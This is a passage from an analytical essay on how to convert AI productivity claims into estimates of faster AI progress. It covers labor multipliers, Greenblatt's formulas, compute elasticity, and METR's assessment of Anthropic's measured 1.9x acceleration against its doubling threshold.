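The same 26% is compatible with a multiplier anywhere from 1.15x to 2.7x, and the range could be wider. If Claude led only work that nobody would otherwise have done, staff would not finish their old work any sooner, and the multiplier would depend entirely on the value of the extra work. An AI that led no work could still double everyone's speed by halving the time each task takes.

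A share of tasks can also differ from a share of working time. Suppose Claude leads 26 of every 100 tasks, but these are mostly short checks on training runs, and together they would take people only 10% of their time. Even if Claude did them all unsupervised, the multiplier would be 1.11x. A month-to-month rise in the share of tasks Claude leads still suggests that it is taking on more of the work, as long as Anthropic keeps counting the same way.

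### Claims that AI is worth an engineer

Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The comparison specifies the human's seniority and an older model as the baseline, which most such claims leave out. But it only sets a lower limit on how many engineers the researchers think the model is worth. They would give the same answer whether they thought it was worth 1.1 engineers or ten. OpenAI could find the number of engineers by offering two, then three, until half of the researchers chose the engineers instead.

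If an extra engineer is worth as much as an existing team member, the answers imply a headcount multiplier above 2x, compared with 1.67x in the trade-off survey. The gap may arise because a new engineer is worth less to a researcher than a colleague who knows the project. Some people may also prefer the model because it is always available and needs no meetings, whatever its effect on their output.

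Cost could reverse the choice. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That would pay for more than one engineer at many companies, although the agents presumably cost OpenAI less than list price to run. The researchers presumably ignored the cost, but a manager with a fixed budget would compare how much each option produces per dollar.

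OpenAI says that it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system succeeds or how much supervision it needs. According to OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

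Supervision can use up most of the gain. Suppose the system does eight hours of an intern's work but takes three hours of a senior researcher's time, and the company values a senior hour at two intern hours. The net gain is two intern hours, a quarter of the work the system did. A human intern needs supervision too, so a fair comparison would subtract supervision time from both the system's work and the intern's.

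The mix of tasks also changes how many workers the system replaces. At the success rates TechRadar reports, agents would finish about 74% of the tasks in a job that is nine tenths monitoring training runs and one tenth writing software to run models, but about 30% if the proportions were reversed. Two teams could therefore accurately report very different figures for the same agent.

Some Anthropic staff claim to be around 12 times as productive, which readers could easily take to mean 11 extra people each. If the staff meant that they would have to work 12 times as fast without AI, the formula at λ = 0.5 makes the AI worth 144 times the headcount. If they meant that 12 copies of themselves could replace them, the gain is equivalent to working about 3.5 times as fast. They may instead have been thinking of how long their current tasks would take by hand, which supports neither conversion.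 The Indian Express adds that staff had reported about half as large a gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both figures refer to working speed, the headcount equivalent would have quadrupled in that time, from 36x to 144x.

"Worth one engineer" is also ambiguous because it can refer to an average engineer or to the next one the company would hire. In a group of 100 with λ at 0.5, the average engineer accounts for 1% of output, but hiring one more would add only about 0.5%. An AI that raises the group's output by 1% is therefore worth one average engineer or about two new hires.

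A claim that specifies these points might read: "Today's agents add as much output to our team of 100 researchers, with its present mix of work, as 30 more mid-career engineers using 2024 models would, after subtracting the time spent supervising the agents or the engineers. The agents cost $2,400 per researcher per day."

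## Converting researcher output into faster AI progress

If AI makes everyone at a company four times as fast, the company's methods improve only about twice as fast, by the estimate of Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on the 4x poll. The staff design and code experiments sooner, but they have to run them on the same number of chips. Greenblatt's formula is:

algorithmic progress multiplier = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

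Labor is the serial labor multiplier, and compute is the factor by which the company's compute for experiments has grown. The formula compares a company that uses AI with the same company without it, so compute is the same in both cases and its term equals 1. If staff work four times as fast, the multiplier is 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. The exponents add to 1, so if the company also had four times the compute, its methods would improve four times as fast.

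Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge:

overall AI progress multiplier = 2/3 × algorithmic progress multiplier + 1/3

Suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year on some test, eight from better methods and four from larger training runs. If methods improve 2.15 times as fast, the eight points become 17.2 and the four stay the same. The total of 21.2 is a little over 1.75 times the old pace.

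The table applies both formulas to several labor multipliers. In the running example, AI doubles the speed of coding, which makes an engineer 1.41 times as productive. If everyone at an AI company gained as much, AI progress would speed up by 14%.

| Serial labor multiplier | Algorithmic progress | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41x (the running example) | 1.21x | 1.14x |
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's best guess for Anthropic) | 1.27x | 1.18x |
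| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll, if it measured working speed) | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 12x (Anthropic staff in October, if they meant working speed) | 3.9x | 2.9x |

Other forecasters get similar results for small gains. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, converts a labor multiplier of 1.6x into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, which corresponds to staff working 1.4 to 2 times as fast. METR's 1.9x for Anthropic is well above the overall speedup Greenblatt expected. For faster staff alone to cause it, they would have to work about 4.7 times as fast.

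The formula takes speed as its input, so headcount figures must first be converted to speed. At λ = 0.5, AI equivalent to quadrupling the staff makes everyone twice as fast. Overall progress then rises 1.31x, instead of the 1.75x that would result from using the headcount multiple as the speed.

### How much the exponents matter

Greenblatt's exponents are guesses, and he also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice hardly matters in the running example, where overall progress rises by 7% with an exponent of 0.3 and by 18% with 0.7, but it matters a lot for large gains.

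| Labor exponent | Algorithmic progress at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor | Labor needed to double algorithmic progress | Labor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Spending shares give a rough check on the labor exponent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that when a company divides its budget well, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when it buys 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training leading models.

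But a company adds labor by hiring more people, not by making them faster, so the one third has to be divided by λ to get an exponent for speed. The result is 0.48 if λ is 0.7 and 0.67 if λ is 0.5. Greenblatt's 0.55 falls in this range, but the salary estimate dates from 2024 and leaves out much of the spending on research.

The compute term may also be less than 1, because AI agents use compute that could otherwise go to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents take a fifth of the compute that a company would otherwise use for experiments, the algorithmic progress multiplier at 4x labor falls from 2.15x to 1.94x.

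The split of progress between algorithms and training runs is another guess. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. In an older estimate, the compute needed falls to a third each year, and in a newer one it falls to a tenth. Training compute has meanwhile grown four- to fivefold a year. If ability depends on the product of the two factors, methods account for about 42% of progress on the older estimate and 60% on the newer one. Doubling the pace of progress would then require staff to work about 9 or 6 times as fast, respectively, compared with 5.3 on Greenblatt's split.

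### Doubling the pace and Anthropic's "order of magnitude"

Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, so under Greenblatt's assumptions researchers would need to be 5.3 times as productive to reach it. Kwa expects Anthropic to reach the threshold when its researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, but his formula covers only algorithmic progress. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, that productivity gain would make AI progress as a whole only 1.67 times as fast. Greenblatt believes that about 8x is needed under the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his formula, that would mean a labor exponent of 0.44.

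Anthropic's own figure was far higher. It wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would require "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported about 4x, which implies roughly 40x.

In Greenblatt's formula, overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress reaches 2.5x, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. The implied exponent x satisfies 40^x = 2.5, so it is about 0.25. At that exponent, the observed 4x would speed up overall progress by 1.28x. At Greenblatt's 0.55, staff working 40 times as fast would speed it up by 5.4x.

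Greenblatt is very skeptical of the claim if "uplift" means anything like working speed. He thinks Anthropic seems to be basing decisions on a model that differs substantially from published ones and is less concerning. He wants the company to publish that model, even informally, or let a third party review it. He also allows for a more innocent reading, in which the poll mostly recorded an impression and Anthropic meant only that overall progress might double once the same poll gives 40x.

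The numbers also fit if staff were thinking of headcount. At λ = 0.5, 40 times the headcount is equivalent to everyone working 6.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by about 2.2x. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it disagrees with Greenblatt about how research works or used a different definition of uplift.

It is also unclear which model's assessment should count an acceleration, because staff build each model with the help of earlier ones. Anthropic argued that if AI had caused Mythos Preview's unusually large gains, the model responsible would not be the one under assessment. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

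Anthropic's documents from November 2026 assess the model separately from the company. Zinner reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing a day later, but the two statements are compatible because the filing relied on expected future models.

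### Whether compute caps the gain

Greenblatt's formula puts no upper limit on the gain from faster staff. Under the formula, staff who worked 1,000 times as fast would improve methods about 45 times as fast with the same chips. It assumes that labor and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so faster thinking can always partly make up for limited compute, for example through better-designed experiments. If the two are strong complements, with an elasticity well below 1, the gain levels off once every chip is running the best experiments anyone can think of.

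For an elasticity ε other than 1, the formula becomes:

algorithmic progress multiplier = (0.55 × labor^((ε − 1)/ε) + 0.45)^(ε/(ε − 1))

The formula for converting researcher output into AI progress differs from the one for coding and other tasks because an engineer can move hours between tasks, while the company's stock of chips stays the same. The table shows the algorithmic progress multiplier.

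| Elasticity between labor and compute | 1.41x labor | 4x labor | 40x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Greenblatt's form) | 1.21x | 2.15x | 7.6x | No limit |
| 0.75 | 1.20x | 2.0x | 4.4x | 11x |
| 0.5 | 1.19x | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 0.25 | 1.16x | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.3x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, algorithmic progress can't quite reach 2.25x, so faster staff alone could never double overall progress. Anthropic's 40x would be the right threshold at an elasticity slightly above 0.5, even with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for small changes. The functional forms barely differ at 1.41x, so people can agree about the effect of today's tools and still disagree widely about full automation.

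Direct evidence on the elasticity is weak. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute was inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute teams get, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The survey would be cheap to run but probably couldn't settle the dispute. If everyone worked twice as fast, algorithmic progress would speed up 1.46x at an elasticity of 1 and 1.38x at 0.5, a difference few managers could detect. A useful experiment would have to change one input by a factor of ten or more.

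History gives some support to Greenblatt's side. The compute available for AI research has grown by a factor of more than ten million since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, while the research workforce has grown far less. If labor and compute were strong complements, researchers should by now have far more compute than they can use, but companies still compete for chips as well as for people.

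Someone who thinks researchers and compute are strong complements can answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading training runs. Those runs have also grown enormously, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have changed little. This reply weakens the historical argument, but it would defeat it only if small experiments were nearly useless.

METR looked for bottlenecks during its eleven weeks with Anthropic's data. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and METR says it has no confidence in the conclusion.

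### The slow-company argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining a company with less labor. The three companies they compare have the same total compute, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Staff | Working time | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | Nobody better than the median researcher at a leading company |
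| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | The usual mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | Everyone as good as the best |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI systems match its best researchers and run 50 times as fast. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so he thinks it should speed up algorithmic progress by at least 10x, with a best guess of 20x. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do very badly but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly better than NormalCorp has to explain why returns to labor run out at about the level of today's researchers.

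If we ignore staff quality and allow for the losses that Greenblatt and Lifland expect as headcount grows, NormalCorp has about 160 times as much labor as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much as NormalCorp. Under Greenblatt's formula, SlowCorp would then progress 16 times slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp 16 times faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, SlowCorp would be about 85 times slower than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be only 2.2 times faster.

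Critics can explain the difference in several ways, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the main ones:

- Extra people add less and less. The example already allows for this by cutting staff only fivefold in one direction and raising it 50-fold in the other.
- A week is too short to start anything, so SlowCorp looks worse than it should. Greenblatt suggests giving its staff two weeks, and adds that 50 uninterrupted years may likewise be worth more than 50 times one year. But he still expects the cut to a week to hurt more than the extra years help.
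- A few excellent researchers may matter more than a good average. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people of a kind NormalCorp already has. Greenblatt accepts this as a possible asymmetry and says a more symmetric version would make AutomatedCorp's best staff superhuman.
- Companies already balance their spending on people and chips, so moving away from the balance in either direction may hurt. A wheat farmer who loses most of her water loses most of her crop, but 100 times the water would hardly help. Greenblatt replies that the balance has shifted enormously as compute has grown, and that companies can't buy faster people at any price.

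In his most general reply, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than humans but have the same amount of compute. The aliens could make the same argument about their own NormalCorp and conclude that faster researchers would hardly help, but they would be wrong if humans do better with that compute. Greenblatt sees no reason to think that the limit lies at the human level unless someone can show from the details of AI research that humans are near it.

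The argument can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it is weak evidence for any particular number. Someone who believes that chips account for most AI progress can consistently expect SlowCorp to do fairly well and AutomatedCorp to gain little. The 10x and 20x figures are guesses about hypothetical companies. Greenblatt's formula gives 16x, but that doesn't independently confirm them, and he considers its constants reasonable only for changes of less than about 30x.

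### What happens after the first speedup

The multipliers describe the pace when staff first become faster, before diminishing returns set in. Easy improvements run out, so keeping the same pace takes ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (people and compute combined) and algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of ability) have both roughly tripled each year.

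On these figures, a single doubling of research effort doubles the pace at first, but the pace then falls back towards its old level as improvements get harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been, a lead of about seven and a half months if efficiency triples every year. The pace would stay doubled only if effort kept growing twice as fast as before.

Growing compute makes it harder to tell how much of a speedup comes from AI. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6x a year (3^0.45) without any help from AI. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, AI research would be 5.1 times as fast, with AI itself contributing a factor of 2. The 5.1x figure is better read as growth in research input than in the pace of progress, because on the figures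 above, effort would have to grow ninefold in two years just to keep the old pace.

AI also causes some of the growth in compute, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Anthropic's threshold, which depends on automated research, leaves out this effect.

Better methods may also depend on more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that methods improved 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. If many improvements pay off only in larger training runs, speeding up researchers would produce less progress once those runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have looked for such improvements because they expected bigger runs, and might find others if compute stopped growing.

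### Whether the loop sustains itself

Diminishing returns might not slow progress if each better model raises research effort enough to make up for them. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems speed up progress even when the number of people, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

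- the return to research, or how many percent methods improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1%
- the response of research effort to more capable models
- the response of the models' capabilities to better methods

They estimate the return to research at about 1 because effort and efficiency have grown at matching rates. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and find that a 1% improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

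The observed gain appears to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1x to the 4x in Anthropic's poll over those 16 points, productivity grew by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate.

The 9% figure also treats labor as the only input to research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, staff working four times as fast raise research effort by a factor of only 2.15. That is about 5% per point, a third of what the loop requires.

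But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If uplift rose to 2x over the first 12 points and then to 4x over the last four, labor productivity would have grown by about 19% per point over those last four, and research effort by about 10%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR (2026) note, two of them, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

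The loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, whose speed AI can at most double, however good the AI becomes. They also describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labor kept producing improvements for longer.

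Acceleration might also be limited to tasks that computers can check automatically, such as optimizing code or solving math problems. Methods would then improve ever faster, while the models' usefulness for other work would grow at about the same pace as before. Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

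## Measuring the pace of AI progress directly

Greenblatt's formulas estimate the pace of progress from researchers' productivity, using several guessed constants. An analyst can avoid those guesses by measuring how fast a company's models improve before and after some date and dividing the new rate by the old one. In Thomas's example, from *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, models that used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index now gain 30, so progress is twice as fast.

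Measuring the pace of progress directly doesn't depend on staff judging their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The measured slope of AI progress would show such a speedup, whatever caused it.

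### Fitting two slopes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Because ability and difficulty share one scale, analysts can compare models evaluated on different tests if enough of the tests overlap. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with little overlap with Epoch AI's public data.

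The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the ratio of two models' scores is meaningless. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 154, which doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro is 1.18 times as capable. The frontier gained 24 points in 17 months, or about 17 points a year, and an analyst can compare that rate with the rate in another period.

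With several models in each period, the analyst fits a line that bends at a chosen date:

score = a + b × time + c × time since the break

The last term is zero before the break, so the old slope is b, the new slope is b + c, and the multiplier is (b + c)/b. The multiplier is sensitive to errors in the old slope because the old slope is the denominator. If the new slope is 29 points a year, an old slope of 13 gives a multiplier of 2.2x, 15 gives 1.9x and 17 gives 1.7x.

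### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR applied this method inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. Zvi quotes METR's list of the information it could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

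METR's 1.9x is the ratio of growth on Anthropic's index since October 2025 to growth before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. These numbers are close to those in Thomas's invented example.

Overall, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear test of success) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval reflects only the scatter of the scores around one fitted line, not uncertainty about the index, the dates or the method. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

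Unreleased models account for part of the result. The Indian Express lists three by codename: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Their scores make it harder to believe that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. As Zvi notes, an analyst with only public models can still argue this, because they have fewer scores after the break.

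METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it had to leave out the evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

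METR is only partly independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis. Outsiders can examine the 1.9x figure, at least in part, but they must rely more on trust for the judgments that the true pace is about 2x and that AI caused most of the rise.

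### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, attributable to AI. People could disagree about each part of this definition.

| Part of the definition | What it requires | Where estimates can diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained | The faster pace has to last | One unusually good model can raise the measured slope for a while |
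| Doubling | At least twice the earlier pace | The answer depends on which earlier period counts, and on whether 1.97x is close enough |
| Pace of progress | How fast the models' capabilities advance | Staff productivity doesn't count, and an index covers only what its benchmarks test |
| Attributable to AI | Automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase | A stricter reader might want AI to cause a doubling by itself |

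The last part of the policy's wording can decide whether the company has reached the threshold. Suppose progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. The company has reached the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the increase. If AI had to produce the doubling alone, the company would fall short, because AI has raised the pace to only 1.8 times what it was.

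The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Both versions can be literally true, but a reader of the public one would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted by KSL).

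In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling. Zvi reports that it put the speedup at 1.5x or more. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

The step from 1.7x to 1.9x therefore reflects different data, not a different definition, and "at least 1.5x" is compatible with both. The disagreement over the threshold is partly definitional, since 1.9x is below two if taken literally and about two if rounded, and a year may or may not be long enough to count as sustained. But all of Anthropic's published estimates fall within METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.9x from 2.1x, so a rule that changes a company's obligations at exactly 2x will be hard to apply by measurement alone.

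Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic's declaration a few days later relied partly on models it expected to have, so it doesn't settle whether the measured slope had doubled by October.

### How the break date changes the multiplier

The multiplier depends on where the analyst puts the bend. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in October 2024, 108 in April 2025, 112 in October 2025, 127 in April 2026 and 141 in October 2026. The table shows each slope, calculated from the first and last scores in the period.

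| Break date | Slope before | Slope after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 16 points a year | 22 points a year | 1.4x |
| October 2025 | 12 points a year | 29 points a year | 2.4x |
| April 2026 | 18 points a year | 28 points a year | 1.6x |

An analyst who looks at the scores and then picks the date where the line seems to bend will tend to pick the date that gives the largest multiplier. Fixing the date in advance, such as at the release of a particular tool, avoids this. But the right date is rarely obvious, because AI tools improve gradually and a better tool affects the next model only after researchers have learned to use it and the company has finished training that model.

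A one-time jump can also look like a lasting change in pace. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, and the company then trains one much larger model that adds an extra 15 points. The index gains 30 points that year, so the pace seems to have doubled. The company did make two years of progress in one, but its underlying pace hasn't changed, and the index gains 15 points again the next year.

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the factor is 1.69x. Both versions leave a clear acceleration after the jump, so METR's data count against a jump alone. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress is now about twice as fast but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. The same post allows that the pattern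 could be noise, since the error bars on the scores are very large.

The choice of which models to include similarly affects the estimate. When dprkay leaves out the Mythos models, the remaining recent models gain 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones indefinitely, so at least one of those rates must change. Anthropic may be using Mythos to train its smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while.

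How often a company releases models can affect the measured pace of progress. If it starts releasing a model every month instead of every six, its record contains more and smaller steps, which can look like faster progress. To test whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI built its data series in four ways, one of which draws straight lines between successive record-holders to remove this effect. It fitted eight types of curve to each series, and its main conclusions held for all four series.

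Unreleased models raise a related problem, because every model has to be dated by the same event, such as its release or the end of its training. Suppose a company's best model finishes training in July and goes on sale in October. If an analyst dates older models by release and this one by the end of training, the latest gain appears to have taken three months less than it did. A gain of 30 points in a year would look like 30 points in nine months, or 40 a year.

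### Whether the scale is even

A slope ratio doesn't change if every point on the index represents twice as much improvement, but it does change if points represent more or less improvement further up the scale. Suppose the index rises from 100 to 115 in one year and to 145 in the next, a 2x acceleration. If each point above 115 represents only 0.6 times as much improvement as the earlier points, the second year's 30 points equal 18 earlier points and the acceleration is 1.2x. If each represents 1.5 times as much, the acceleration is 3x.

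*General capability*, an essay on benchmark scales, argues that a benchmark score could relate in almost any way to the capability people care about. In aircraft controls, nearly all the value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors. In scientific discovery, succeeding once in a hundred attempts might already transform a field, and raising the success rate would add comparatively little.

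Converting the index into another unit can turn a steady rise into an accelerating one. As dprkay points out, a steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete. If task length doubles with every five points and the index rises 15 points a year, models that start at one-hour tasks reach eight-hour tasks after one year and 64-hour tasks after two. The yearly gain in hours grows eightfold, from 7 to 56, even though the index rises at a constant pace.

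The way real scores are presented can affect how fast AI progress appears. In a discussion on Todd's blog, one reader pointed out that two charts featuring Claude Mythos used the same Anthropic data. Mythos looked on trend in the chart that converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, but in the system card for Opus 4.7 it appeared to be about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

An uneven scale is a weaker objection to METR's result than to a long-run forecast, because the comparison covers only about two and a half years and, to explain the result, the scale would have to change its meaning around October 2025. That could happen if Anthropic began training its models on tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks. METR acknowledges that the index mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in less well-defined work. Naam, in *The Most Important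 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks in general have this problem. He finds that the length of real research tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less of it.

METR also gives reasons why the index could understate progress. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, says that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR doesn't say which error is larger.

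### Attributing the acceleration to AI

To judge how much of the increase came from AI, METR considered other possible causes, including training compute. Compute grows every year, but steady growth adds about the same number of points each year, so compute could make the slope steeper only if its growth sped up. METR is confident that this did not happen.

Interviews and surveys provided more direct support. Staff reported large gains from AI, and METR found these reports hard to interpret but consistent with a doubling of the pace. Staff also said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work was starting to contribute. From this and the redacted evidence, METR estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

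If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress 1.72 times as fast. Splitting the increase on a logarithmic scale instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also convert METR's findings to about 1.7x. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, and under Greenblatt's formulas, speeding up progress this much would require staff to work about 3.7 times as fast.

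The result surprised them because in August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Their forecasts therefore depend heavily on the 80%, which METR calls very uncertain. If AI caused only half of a 1.9x acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.45x.

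Ruling out other causes explains an acceleration only if the analyst has thought of them all. Anthropic also hired more people. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a reason for faster progress, and one considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a more specific rival explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). He or she points out that the best scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.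 Nobody attributed that acceleration to AI doing research, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak.

But nostalgebraist shows that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The two companies may therefore have had the same speedup from the same method, a year apart. On this account, Anthropic's steeper slope is real and visible even in its public models, while the industry frontier has risen at a steady rate since 2024. This could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models, since OpenAI's early gains make progress before October 2025 look faster.

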